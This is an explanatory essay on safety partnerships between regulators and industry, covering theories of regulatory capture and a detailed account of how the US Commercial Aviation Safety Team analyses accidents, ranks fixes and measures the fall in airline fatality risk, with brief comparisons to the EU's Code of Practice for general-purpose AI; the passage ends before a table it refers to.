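# Safety partnerships between industry and regulators: US airline safety teams and the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

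## What a safety partnership is, and what counts as capture

A safety partnership is an arrangement in which a regulator and the firms it regulates share part of the safety work. A well-known example in US aviation is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which government, manufacturers, airlines and unions founded in 1997 to study accidents together. The European Union tried something related for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different kinds of task. Independent experts drafted its Code of Practice for these models with input from about a thousand participants, including the companies the Code would bind.

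In both fields, the firms hold most of the knowledge about hazards. An airline has the recordings of its own flights and the reports of its own pilots, and an AI company can test a model for months before anyone outside has seen it. A regulator needs that knowledge to find a danger before it kills people. But whoever supplies the facts also affects which problems come up, how serious they look and which remedies seem practical, so relying on the firms' knowledge also exposes the regulator to their influence. Reiss (2012), a legal scholar, argues that name-calling about this is unhelpful. Industry can help regulators avoid the unintended harms of their own rules, and Reiss sees the useful task as an empirical one, finding out when a close relationship serves the public interest and when it undermines it.

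### The two regulators

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs the country's air traffic control, has made cooperation a formal policy. In *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016), the agency described a "Compliance Philosophy" that it had developed the year before. It reasoned that an operator who fears punishment for an honest mistake will hide it. The FAA kept enforcement for reckless conduct, repeated failures, falsification and broken commitments.

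The AI Office is much younger. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created it inside one of its own departments by a decision of January 2024. Under the EU's AI Act, the office supervises providers, the companies that develop general-purpose AI models and place them on the EU market. According to the Commission, it can evaluate models, request information and corrective measures, and apply sanctions. It is small for the job. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a reply to the European Parliament reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* (Agence Europe). Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act relies heavily on industry self-regulation, and that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise needed to oversee AI agents (systems that pursue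 goals with little human supervision).

### Analysing hazards, writing rules, checking compliance

Partners can share three quite different jobs, and the risk of undue influence varies between them.

In shared hazard analysis, the regulator and the firms examine the same evidence about what could cause harm and try to agree on causes, priorities and fixes. Their interests overlap a good deal here, since a crash is a disaster for the airline as well as its passengers. They are more likely to disagree about the cost of the fixes.

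Writing rules together is riskier because the rules impose costs on the firms that help write them, which gives each firm a reason to want looser wording whatever the evidence shows. A large firm may also have a reason to want stricter wording, if it can afford to comply and its smaller rivals cannot.

When a regulator and a firm share the work of checking compliance, the firm supplies some of the evidence that it is following the rules. In January 2015 the FAA ordered most US commercial airlines to set up safety management systems within three years. These are company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks, and each airline designs its own. The FAA still does its own inspections and audits, without which it would rely largely on the airlines' own accounts of their compliance.

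Success at one of these jobs is weak evidence about the others. A team may correctly work out why aircraft fly into mountains, but that doesn't settle whether its member airlines should draft the next regulation or inspect their own maintenance.

### What counts as capture

The modern theory of capture goes back to the economist George Stigler, although his article *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler claimed that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry", which then has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. Because the state has a power to compel that companies lack, industries want four things from it: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures that hold back substitute products or promote complementary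 ones, and price-fixing. Subsidies draw in new firms that claim a share of the money, so Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then decided which airlines could enter the market and had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

Stigler's way of proving the theory was to look at who gained from a regulation and to infer its purpose from that. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss think this far too easy. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, cite an objection by the economist Roger Noll: every regulation shifts income from somebody to somebody else, so a search for winners will always find some. In their own definition, capture is the process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently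 or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should show three things:

- a statement of the public interest in the case, definite enough for others to refute;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

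Access and lobbying are far from enough to establish capture. A company may lobby and lose, lobby for what the regulator was going to do anyway, or bring accurate facts that make the rule better. A motive doesn't prove much either, since nearly every regulated firm has one. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the older such a body became, the more it would take the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only what one interested lawyer predicted, not what the commission later did. Even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Carpenter and Moss consider the closest American case to a full demonstration of capture, there is no firm proof that the airlines' actions caused the policy.

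Carpenter and Moss admit that such a strict test will miss some real cases of capture, and they accept this because they think false alarms are now far more common. That trade-off is harder to accept in safety regulation, where evidence of what a firm intended may emerge only after people have died. It makes sense to state which of the test's three parts the evidence meets, and to use the word "capture" only for cases that meet all three.

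Carpenter and Moss also distinguish corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or enforcement relaxed, from the kind Stigler worried about, in which an industry acquires regulation to shut out rivals. A safety regulator is more exposed to corrosive capture. They call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than with none, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. Capture can also be cultural, when officials come to share the industry's assumptions after years of contact and cannot easily think of a problem in other terms. Even then, Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that the firms intended this result and that it harmed the public.

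The law professor Wendy Wagner describes how capture can happen without anyone intending it, even when officials are determined to resist. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) studies how the US Environmental Protection Agency makes rules on pollution and toxic substances. US law obliges an agency to consider everything that participants submit and puts no limit on the amount, whereas appeal courts cap the length of a brief. Letters, calls, meetings, memoranda, formal comments and petitions pile up over the life of a rule. Each addition makes it more expensive to keep up, until groups with little money drop out and the staff face one well-financed side that can also threaten to sue. Wagner calls this outcome information capture, and some firms bring it about on purpose.

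An accidental flood of paper would fail Carpenter and Moss's third requirement, so it is not capture in the sense used here, though it may serve the public just as badly. A reply to Stigler that ProMarket published for his article's fiftieth anniversary argues that regulators mostly care whether a rule will do good, so what matters is the information they receive and why they believe it. Poor information, or misplaced trust in it, is the more likely way for a partnership that exists to exchange information to go wrong.

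### Why cooperation invites capture

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) present the dilemma as a game borrowed from the political scientist John Scholz. A firm that emits sulphur can comply in good faith, looking for the best way to cut pollution, or it can evade the rules. The regulator can be flexible, overlooking technical breaches by a firm that is making a real effort, or it can enforce every rule strictly. The table gives the sulphur removed each year, which is what the regulator cares about, and the cost to the firm.

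| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies in good faith | 100 tons removed; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3 million |

Suppose the firm and the regulator meet only once. Evasion is cheaper for the firm whether the regulator cooperates ($1 million against $2 million) or is strict ($3 million against $4 million). Strictness removes more sulphur whatever the firm does. So the firm evades and the regulator is strict, which removes 75 tons at a cost to the firm of $3 million, although mutual cooperation would have removed 100 tons for $2 million. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of two parties who would both gain from cooperating but each have a reason not to.

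The two sides can sustain cooperation if they meet repeatedly. Each can play tit for tat, which means cooperating until the other defects, defecting in response, and cooperating again when the other returns to cooperation. This works if both care enough about the future. Ayres and Braithwaite's article *Tripartism* (1991) gives the exact condition. With the figures in the table, each side must value the next round at more than half as much as the present one. Both value the next round less if they may never meet again.

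Regular contact therefore encourages cooperation, corruption and capture for the same reason. Ayres and Braithwaite point to a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, which found that agencies prosecuted less when they dealt with few companies, covered a single industry, sent the same inspectors to the same firms, and hired many inspectors from that industry. These conditions help trust grow, but they are also what one would look for if one suspected a regulator of being too lenient. The usual precautions against capture, such as rotating inspectors and narrowing their discretion, also damage cooperation.

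To model capture, Ayres and Braithwaite let the regulator give some weight, α, to the firm's interests. Its payoff becomes

α × (the firm's payoff) + (1 − α) × (the regulator's original payoff).

At α = 0 the regulator cares only about sulphur, and at α = 1 it wants exactly what the firm wants. To apply this to the table, we assume that removing 25 tons of sulphur is worth $1 million to the public. When the firm evades, strict enforcement then gains the public $1 million and costs the firm $2 million. A regulator with α below one third will enforce. Above one third, the firm's loss outweighs the public's gain, so the regulator lets the evasion pass, and a firm that knows this will evade. Removal then falls from 100 tons under cooperation to 50, which loses the public $2 million and saves the firm $1 million.

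The same sympathy can also protect cooperation. A regulator that cares nothing for the firm is tempted to press one that is already cooperating for an extra 25 tons. Once its sympathy passes the same threshold of one third, it leaves such a firm alone. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture" and want to encourage it. It would not be capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition, because the public gains from the cooperation it protects. But a regulator can slide from treating honest firms fairly into indulging dishonest ones, and in this example both begin at the same threshold.

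### The third party

Their remedy, which they call tripartism, is to give a union or public-interest group access to all the information the regulator has, a place in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. Workplace safety is their clearest example. Elected union safety representatives accompany the inspector, ask questions at the closing meeting, receive the report, and can take the firm to court themselves if they think the inspector has wrongly let it off. Most Australian states had recently reformed their laws in roughly this way.

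In the model, a firm that wants its evasion tolerated must now win over the regulator and every group with the power to act, because any one of them can enforce the law. If each costs the same to win over, adding three groups makes capture four times as expensive as capturing the regulator alone, while the firm's gain does not change. New groups may also form if the existing ones are captured. Braithwaite later summarized the claim without qualification in *Responsive regulation*, writing that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless there is a third party.

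The evidence does not support such an unqualified statement. In the 1991 article, Ayres and Braithwaite called their case "purely theoretical" and asked for practical trials. Scholz found that, across 34 US states, labour involvement was associated with less effective enforcement of workplace safety. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that Scholz measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, which bad enforcement may well increase. They concede that firms can capture groups too, and that some groups prefer a glorious fight to a useful settlement, though they expect this preference to fade as groups gain real power. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their book, argues that they are too trusting, since interest groups exert influence in many subtle ways and giving them regulatory powers is unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare.

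Two limits of Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme matter for aviation and AI. They designed it for carrying out settled laws, and thought a single public-interest group was too narrow a basis for writing new ones. They also say that tripartism will fail where the weaker party lacks power and information of its own. Wagner shows how easily this can happen, since the right to see every document does little for a group that lacks the resources to read them.

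### Five questions for any partnership

These arguments suggest what to ask of each case.

1. What evidence do the partners pool? A regulator that receives raw data can reach its own conclusions, whereas one that receives a firm's summary has to trust the firm's selection.
2. Who is in the room? It matters whether unions, independent experts or public-interest groups see the same material as the firms and attend the same meetings, and whether they have the staff to use it.
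3. How do the partners measure success? Deaths per flight can embarrass everyone involved. A count of meetings held or commitments signed cannot.
4. What legal backstop exists? Binding duties and penalties have to remain in force if voluntary cooperation fails, and the regulator has to be willing to use them. In the sulphur game, a firm has no reason to stay honest if the regulator can never turn strict.
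5. Who outside can check? Someone with no stake in the partnership needs enough access to test its claims, and the freedom to publish the answer or take it to court.

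## How the Commercial Aviation Safety Team finds causes and chooses fixes

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who worked with CAST for more than ten years, wrote in AeroSafety World (2007) that the accidents caused a crisis of public confidence in air travel. The White House set up a commission under Vice President Al Gore in August 1996, and Congress soon formed another under former congressman Norman Mineta. In February 1997 the Gore commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent within ten years, which CAST later adopted. Both commissions urged the government and the industry to plan the work together.

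The goal was ambitious because the fatal accident rate had barely changed in three decades. According to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), a review by Congress's audit office, large US airlines had 26 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959. The rate fell to one or fewer after large jets arrived in the 1960s, then stayed fairly steady. The auditors estimated that if the rate didn't change, traffic growth would increase fatal accidents from six a year to nine by 2007.

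During the 1990s, the FAA, the industry and Congress together produced over a thousand safety recommendations. But the FAA and industry groups studied some of the same hazards separately, and officials on both sides told GAO that such efforts generally failed when one group didn't coordinate with the others whose help it needed.

In January 1997 the airlines' trade association, Boeing and the largest pilots' union founded a team to coordinate their safety work. Bozin, the association's safety director, writes in *Commercial Aviation Safety Team* that the founders chose to begin without the government. They published a safety agenda in December 1997, and four months later the FAA announced its own programme, Safer Skies, with a closely matching list of problems. Bozin calls the similarity "no coincidence", since the two sides had begun meeting early in 1998 to merge their efforts. Most accounts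 date the merged body, CAST, to 1997, when its first joint team started work, but Bozin dates it to mid-1998.

The industry published a list of priorities before the FAA did, which could be a warning sign. But if airlines and manufacturers influenced the FAA's choice, they did not steer it towards trivial hazards. GAO found that the six problems Safer Skies chose for commercial aviation accounted for about 79 percent of fatal accidents between 1988 and 1997. Three of them (pilots losing control, pilots flying sound aircraft into the ground, and accidents during approach and landing) accounted for 58 of the 85 accidents.

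### Members

CAST has two chairs, one from government and one from industry. Each member organisation sends a senior official with the authority to commit it to specific actions. SKYbrary's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST)*, an entry in an online library of aviation safety, gives these members:

- **Government:** the FAA, NASA, the US Department of Defense and Transport Canada.
- **Employees:** the Air Line Pilots Association, the Coalition of Airline Pilots Associations and the National Air Traffic Controllers Association.
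- **Industry:** Airbus, Boeing, General Electric (for all engine makers), three airline associations, the Aerospace Industries Association, Airports Council International and the Flight Safety Foundation.

The controllers' union has not always been a full member. In slides for a regional meeting, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (2016) listed it as an observer, alongside a flight attendants' union and the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent federal agency that investigates accidents.

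The unions partly serve as the third party that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted in any close relationship between regulator and firm. Pilots know what happens in the cockpit and share the danger. But CAST includes the unions without giving them any power to prosecute, and no group on its member list represents passengers.

CAST was still operating in the autumn of 2025, when the FAA and the research organisation MITRE briefed a pilots' union council on its work (ALPA, 2025). According to a notice in SKYbrary's *CAST Reports*, the older industry-government teams have moved into a new US Aviation Safety Team, which is meant to connect data and executive decisions across different kinds of aviation. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, still lists CAST among the active national teams on its regional pages, so CAST seems to have kept its identity within the new structure.

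### From accident reports to a list of possible fixes

CAST begins a study by chartering a joint analysis team for one type of accident, with at least one chair from each side. Each team has 45 to 50 specialists, according to a CAST overview from about 2008.

The specialists take a set of accident reports and write out each accident as a detailed sequence of events, including what the pilots and controllers did and what equipment failed. They ask what went wrong at each point and why. They may identify problems that the official investigators never mentioned. For every problem they propose remedies, which CAST calls interventions, and rate how well each would prevent similar accidents.

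The first team used ten reports on terrain accidents from several countries, and by November 1998 it had 106 possible interventions. Because ten is a small sample, the team also compared its findings with earlier studies, including a Flight Safety Foundation study of more than 250 accidents and incidents. GAO found that the causes and remedies were similar. Later teams had less earlier research to draw on, so the one studying loss of control examined more accidents. The team studying runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it shouldn't be, added incidents because few incursions had killed anyone.

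The analysis team rates only how effective each proposed fix would be. CAST leaves cost, and any need for new regulation, to a separate implementation team. The first analysis team also considered feasibility, but CAST changed the process afterwards. The change makes it harder for a member to disguise an objection about cost as a technical judgement, because the team records the effectiveness rating before the discussion of cost begins. It is not a complete safeguard, because the same organisations staff both kinds of team and some people have served on both.

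### How CAST scores the fixes

The implementation team judges whether each intervention is practical on six criteria, which Matthews lists in AeroSafety World:

- technical: can anyone actually do it?
- financial: can the members pay for it?
- operational: will it fit into the aviation system and produce results?
- schedule: can the members finish it in the stated time?
- regulatory: can they avoid a lengthy rulemaking process?
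- sociological: will the public accept it?

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Accident Reduction (ALAR) Joint Safety Implementation Team (JSIT)* (2001) shows the arithmetic. The analysis team for approach and landing accidents had passed on 192 interventions, of which it had rated 171. Effectiveness ran from 0 to 6. Small groups of specialists then gave each intervention a feasibility value between 1 and 3, and the full implementation team adjusted these values until everyone agreed. The formula for ranking was simple:

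priority score = effectiveness × feasibility

The highest possible score was therefore 18. The team set a cutoff of 5.1 after sorting the interventions by score, so it could already see which proposals any given cutoff would exclude. To reach 5.1, an intervention needed an effectiveness rating of 1.7 if it had the highest feasibility rating and 5.1 if it had the lowest.

The team had grouped the interventions into 20 projects. A project counted as high priority if at least one of its interventions reached 5.1, and 13 qualified. The table shows what happened to all 20.

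| Outcome | Projects |
|---|---|
| CAST approved a new detailed plan | 5: aircraft design, flight crew training, cockpit equipment, maintenance procedures, safety culture |
| High priority, but earlier terrain projects or another FAA programme already dealt with the main proposals | 6, including terrain warning systems |
| High priority, but other projects covered the main proposals | 1: standard operating procedures |
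| Recommended for research | 2: equipment that monitors aircraft systems for wear, and a group of unrated ideas |
| Below the line or unrated, but already under way as a terrain project | 2: routine analysis of flight data, and low-altitude warnings from air traffic control |
| Below the line, with no project of its own | 4: charts, data links, ground equipment, crew teamwork training |

Even a project that missed the line could return in another form. The approved plan for flight crew training, for example, included crew teamwork.

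According to GAO, CAST then seeks funding in two rounds. Members first take the general idea to their own organisations for tentative approval, and those that will do the work tentatively promise funds. The implementation team then writes a detailed plan of who will do what, by when and at what cost. CAST gives final approval only after members have gone back to their organisations and obtained a firm commitment. The result is a safety enhancement, a specific fix that members have agreed to carry out.

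### Measuring results and comparing costs

Enhancements from different teams compete for the same money, so CAST set up a permanent measurement team to compare them. This team gives each past accident a severity score and estimates how much of that accident's risk each enhancement would have removed. In symbols, this amounts to

predicted risk reduction = Σ(sᵢ × eᵢ) ÷ Σsᵢ

where sᵢ is the severity of accident i and eᵢ is the share of its risk that the enhancement would have removed. Suppose one accident killed everyone aboard (s = 1) and another killed a fifth of them (s = 0.2). A fix that would have halved the risk of the first and done nothing about the second has a predicted reduction of 0.5 ÷ 1.2, or about 42 percent. These are expert estimates about accidents that have already happened, so they are most useful for ranking one fix against another.

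The measurement team also tracks whether members keep their promises. GAO found in 2000 that members had begun carrying out fixes before CAST had a tracking system, and that the system CAST then proposed lacked interim milestones and the names of the people responsible. By 2001, CAST required a lead organisation for each project and for each piece of work within it, with milestones to report against.

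To decide how much to spend, CAST charted cost against risk reduction. The chart in AeroSafety World compares four packages:

- the enhancements already completed;
- the completed and planned enhancements, as far as members would have carried them out by 2007;
- the same enhancements at the level expected by 2020;
- everything the implementation teams had proposed, also at the 2020 level.

CAST estimated that reducing risk by 73 percent would cost the government and industry $540 million over 13 years. The chart's cost scale runs to $10 billion, which suggests that the full list was many times more expensive. Matthews wrote that the proposals CAST left unfunded would have added little safety at a prohibitive cost. CAST also estimated that accidents cost airlines an average of $90 per flight, and that its plan would cut this to $32. At the traffic levels of the time, that would save more than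 $670 million a year.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) has changed its method as accidents have become rarer. It now draws on incidents and pooled flight data as well as crashes, and for some subjects one team handles both analysis and implementation. When CAST studied runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, it skipped the event-by-event analysis because other organisations had already done it. To choose new subjects, it plots how deadly a type of accident is against how soon the next one is likely at current rates. As a rough rule, it studies types of accident expected at least once in 20 years and monitors rarer ones.

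In March 2016, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) counted 96 safety enhancements, of which its members had completed 68. Recent ones dealt with crews who lose track of their aircraft's attitude or energy, with departure and arrival routes, and with runway excursions. The index in SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* now has 127 entries. CAST reported that fatality risk fell 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, then set a goal of halving it from 2010 to 2025.

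### From terrain accidents to terrain warnings

In controlled flight into terrain, a qualified crew flies a working aircraft into the ground without realising the danger, usually at night or in cloud. Bozin identified it as the main cause of airline deaths worldwide in the decade to 1996. It was less common in the United States, which had complete radar coverage and already required a simpler ground warning device.

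The fix was a terrain awareness and warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and alerts the crew to high ground ahead. The older device mainly measured height above the ground directly below, so crews had little warning if the land rose steeply.

CAST made the new system its first safety enhancement. The team's *Implementation Plan for Terrain Avoidance Warning System (TAWS)* (1999) aimed to fit the system to every US airliner and eliminate this type of accident. CAST estimated the airlines' cost at about $328.3 million, including the equipment on new aircraft delivered up to 2008. It set dates for issuing the technical standard and final rule, fitting the system to existing aircraft, and providing guidance for crews and mechanics.

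| Part of the fix | Voluntary action | FAA requirement |
|---|---|---|
| New aircraft | Boeing, Airbus and others already fitted the system as standard | The planned rule covered all new airliners |
| Aircraft in service | The main airline association's members were fitting about 4,300 aircraft, over 90 percent of the US fleet, mostly by 2003 | The whole fleet had to comply by early 2005 under the plan |
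| Crew training | Airlines were adding terrain training to their courses | The planned rule was to make the training compulsory |

The FAA asked its inspectors to find any airline that wasn't training crews to avoid terrain and to request that it start. According to SKYbrary's *SE012*, every US airline already provided this training.

The FAA proposed its rule in August 1998, three months before CAST's first analysis team reported and a year before the implementation plan, and issued the final rule in March 2000. CAST therefore did not originate the requirement, but it confirmed that the remedy suited the accidents and organised the certification, training and guidance that airlines needed to use it.

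Airlines began installing the system in March 1996, well before the FAA proposed the rule, though some may have acted because they expected one. By the end of 1999 about 4,000 aircraft had the system, and the manufacturer told GAO of 14 cases in which an alert had let pilots avoid a crash. The rule still mattered because it set a legal deadline for the remaining operators, which also assured the airlines that had paid early that their rivals would have to follow. CAST's planners expected smaller operators to complain about the expense and challenge the FAA's data, which could delay the rule.

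After the equipment was installed, pooled airline data showed that some warnings sounded when the aircraft was in no danger, and that pilots were becoming desensitised to them. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), CAST adopted two more enhancements to deal with the causes, and reports of these nuisance warnings fell. A regulator that only checked whether each aircraft carried the equipment would have missed the problem.

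According to the FAA, airlines choose whether to adopt CAST's fixes, but the agency expects them to assess the risks CAST has identified. An inspector who finds that an airline has not done so may put it under closer surveillance.

### Why competitors agreed

Airlines compete on fares and routes, but they gain little from a rival's crash. Most passengers cannot judge how well an airline trains its pilots, so a run of accidents makes them nervous about flying in general. An airline that advertised itself as the safe choice would remind passengers of the danger. Bozin cited projections that, as air traffic grew, the world would lose nearly one airliner a week by 2016 at the existing accident rate.

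A common interest in safety does not settle who pays for it. An airline that installs expensive equipment while its rivals wait has higher costs than they do, and it still suffers when one of their planes crashes. CAST's approval process reduces this problem because everyone sees the cost and makes a firm promise before the work starts. A senior official who makes a promise in front of competitors, unions and the regulator will find it awkward to break. CAST's members also meet repeatedly, which is the condition that sustains cooperation in Ayres and Braithwaite's sulphur game.

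Because CAST decides by consensus, companies could join without fearing that a majority would vote them into an expense they could not accept. Members could also speak frankly, because CAST keeps their opinions confidential and does not share sensitive data without the owner's permission. George Finelli, a former head of NASA's aviation safety programme, said in NASA's *Aviation Safety Takes Center Stage* that the team was unusual because its members volunteered to change what they did.

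### Does consensus screen out costly fixes?

The drawback of these protections is that the organisations that will pay can block anything they don't want to fund, because nothing happens without their agreement. GAO warned in 2000 that cost would probably constrain the teams' choices unless someone guaranteed the money.

Two other groups in Safer Skies suggest how this can happen. The cabin safety team ruled out any measure that needed a new regulation, because some participants thought rulemaking was too slow and unlikely to produce consensus. It ended up with leaflets, announcements and other passenger education. The committee for private and other small aircraft considered cost and feasibility much earlier than CAST did, and it favoured training and other measures that pilots could afford.

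CAST's scoring formula is less restrictive. If the six feasibility criteria count equally and each runs from 1 to 3, a fix with the worst score for cost and the best for everything else has a feasibility of 2.67. It needs an effectiveness of about 1.9 to meet the cutoff, compared with 1.7 for a fix with the best score on every criterion. If it is also slow and needs a new regulation, it needs 2.55. A highly effective but expensive fix can therefore pass the scoring. It is more likely to fail later, when members have to commit the money.

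The most troubling case is loss of control, which was the largest single cause of fatal US airline accidents. CAST did not start analyzing it until September 1999, 17 months after the FAA announced Safer Skies. FAA participants told GAO that starting with well-studied problems had helped the teams develop their method. That is a sensible reason, but the choice delayed work on loss of control.

The eventual fixes for loss of control included five that applied only to new aircraft designs. They covered automatic flight controls, displays and alerts, icing, protection against dangerous manoeuvres, and vertical path displays. Bozin had pointed out that most of the aircraft that would fly in 2007 had already been built or designed, and that technical improvements would have little effect unless airlines could add them to the existing fleet. Limiting the fixes to new designs spared airlines the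 cost of refitting old aircraft, but it meant these fixes could do very little towards the 2007 goal.

A later team worked on the same problem from 2010 and chose a short list of voluntary engineering fixes. The team's co-chair, a Boeing specialist, said some of the technologies might not be in wide use until 2035 (Rosenkrans, 2015, *Partners and Programs*).

This pattern is what one would expect if cost strongly influenced the choice of fixes, but it doesn't prove that airlines or manufacturers vetoed a fix their own experts had rated highly. New cockpit systems also take years to certify, and some are hard to install in older aircraft. CAST says the rejected proposals offered little safety for a great deal of money, but this relies on estimates by the organisations that would have paid.

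A better defence of consensus is that recommendations made without it are often not fully carried out. GAO examined 256 safety recommendations that government auditors and accident investigators had made to the FAA. The agency usually agreed with such recommendations, but it had fully carried out only 64 percent of the 256. It also missed the deadline for 15 of the 23 near-term actions in its own 1998 plan against runway incursions. An ambitious fix that nobody has promised to fund may therefore save fewer lives than a modest one that every airline adopts.

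Cooperation can also lead to mandatory measures. Manufacturers began a study of engines that break apart and throw out debris, and the FAA later joined it. The joint team's experts agreed that more thorough inspections were needed, and the FAA began ordering them in April 1999. The orders affected more than 90 percent of the jet engines in use at US airlines.

The FAA could also impose a fix that CAST had turned down. That would be awkward, though, because the FAA co-chairs the team and would have helped decide that the fix was not worth the money.

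## How much of the 83 percent fall in fatality risk the team can claim

The FAA has given CAST different amounts of credit for the fall. In its 2018 account of airline safety, it wrote that CAST's work, "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", had virtually eliminated the traditional causes of airline accidents, and that US fatality risk fell 83 percent from 1998 to 2008 as a result. In its 2016 summary of its safety programmes, the agency shares the credit in the same way in one paragraph but credits the whole 83 percent to CAST in another.

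Neither version refers to CAST's original goal. According to Bozin, CAST promised in its first charter to cut the *fatal accident rate* of US airlines by 80 percent by 2007. Fatality risk is a different measure, and the two can give very different results.

### Fatal accidents and fatality risk

The fatal accident rate is the number of accidents in which anyone dies, divided by the number of flights. Fatality risk also takes account of how many of the people aboard survive. ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview*, a set of slides on CAST's method, defines it as a person's chance of dying in an accident on a randomly chosen flight:

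fatality risk = Σ(share of people aboard who died in each accident) ÷ number of flights

Here is an invented example, with three fatal accidents in each of two periods.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 10 million | 10 million |
| Share of people aboard who died | 100%, 50% and 10% | 10%, 10% and 10% |
| Fatal accidents per million flights | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fatality risk per million flights | 1.6 ÷ 10 = 0.16 | 0.3 ÷ 10 = 0.03 |

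Fatality risk falls by 81 percent, while the fatal accident rate doesn't change at all.

Between 1987 and 2000, US airlines had 62 accidents that killed someone aboard, in about 118 million departures. Weighted by the share of people aboard who died, these were equivalent to the loss of 43.9 full aircraft, a fatality risk of about 1 in 2.7 million flights. Three of the accidents involved turbulence and together added only 0.03 of an aircraft to the total. CAST leaves out hijackings and other security events, so the attacks of September 2001 do not affect its figures.

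There is a good case for CAST's measure. In *Measure for Measure*, the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett (2007) compared nine ways of measuring airline safety and preferred this one. He pointed out that counting fatal accidents makes a year with two accidents that kill one passenger each look twice as bad as a year with one crash that kills hundreds. Counting deaths has a different flaw, because a crash into a mountain looks three times as bad if the plane happens to carry three times as many people. Barnett also found that the choice matters in practice, since the correlation between the yearly US fatal accident rate and the risk of death per flight was only 0.41 from 1987 to 2006, where 1 would mean that they moved in lockstep.

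The campaign missed its goal under its original measure. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Percentage of Performance Targets Met or Not Met* gives a three-year average of 0.022 fatal accidents per 100,000 departures for 2007, against a target of 0.010. A later federal review, *Detailed Information on the FAA Aviation Safety Assessment*, gives 0.023. If meeting the target meant the full 80 percent cut, the starting rate was about 0.05 and the rate fell by about 55 percent.

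After the FAA missed its 2006 target, its administrator, Marion Blakey, said the agency was looking for new ways to measure progress, FlightGlobal reported. In fiscal year 2008 it replaced the fatal accident rate with deaths per 100 million people aboard, which is not CAST's measure either. CAST's measurement team already weighted accidents by severity when it ranked possible fixes, and Barnett's reasons for preferring fatality risk hold whoever benefits from them, even if the timing of the FAA's change looks convenient. So the 83 percent is a fair measure of something important, though it doesn't show that CAST reached its first goal.

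### The choice of years

US airline accidents killed one person in 1998 and three in 2008, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*, so the 83 percent fall cannot come from comparing those two years alone. The FAA does not specify in its two summaries which years it compared, but the slides on CAST's method plot fatality risk as a five-year moving average. The figure therefore most likely compares 1994–98 with 2004–08.

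The first of those periods was exceptionally bad, with 796 deaths against 90 in the second, a fall of 89 percent. If we start from 1990–93 instead, deaths fall from about 31 a year to 18, or 41 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting point, although the 41 percent figure understates the fall in risk because it ignores the growth in traffic and leaves out most commuter flights before 1997.

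CAST was created because of the run of crashes in the mid-1990s. When a programme starts after an unusually bad period, results usually improve even if the programme does nothing, because bad luck rarely lasts. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Airline accidents are also so rare that chance has a large effect on any single year's count. The FAA's target for fiscal 2004 allowed three fatal accidents, and two occurred, according to Defense Daily's *To make an intractable problem go away*. If fatal accidents happen independently and average three a year, about one year in 20 will have none, and almost one in five will have five or more.

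Longer periods reduce both problems, and they still show a large and lasting fall. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts the equivalent of 13.9 full aircraft lost, or 0.6 a year, compared with 3.1 a year in 1987–2000. The periods overlap by a year, but the fall is 81 percent even before adjusting for traffic. Fatal airline accidents also fell, from 71 in 1983–2000 to 23 in 2001–2017, according to a National Transportation Safety Board count reported by the Flight Safety Foundation.

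### What might have happened without CAST

Barnett's figures suggest that passengers' risk of death was already falling before CAST, even though GAO found that the fatal accident rate had barely changed for three decades. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents of all kinds on US domestic jets more than doubled, but those that killed more than half the passengers fell by a factor of eight. The risk of death on domestic flights in rich countries fell from 1 in 4 million in the 1980s to 1 in 13 million in the 1990s, mostly before CAST had done anything.

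Fatality risk also fell worldwide. Werfelman (2024), in *Steady Improvement*, reports that the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has fallen by about half every ten years for five decades. According to *Flying's never been safer, says MIT study* (2024), there was one death for every 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 and one for every 7.9 million in 2008–17.

The share of the fall that can be credited to CAST depends on which trend one expects would have continued without it. In the table, the risk in 1998 is set at 100, so the 83 percent fall brings it to 17.

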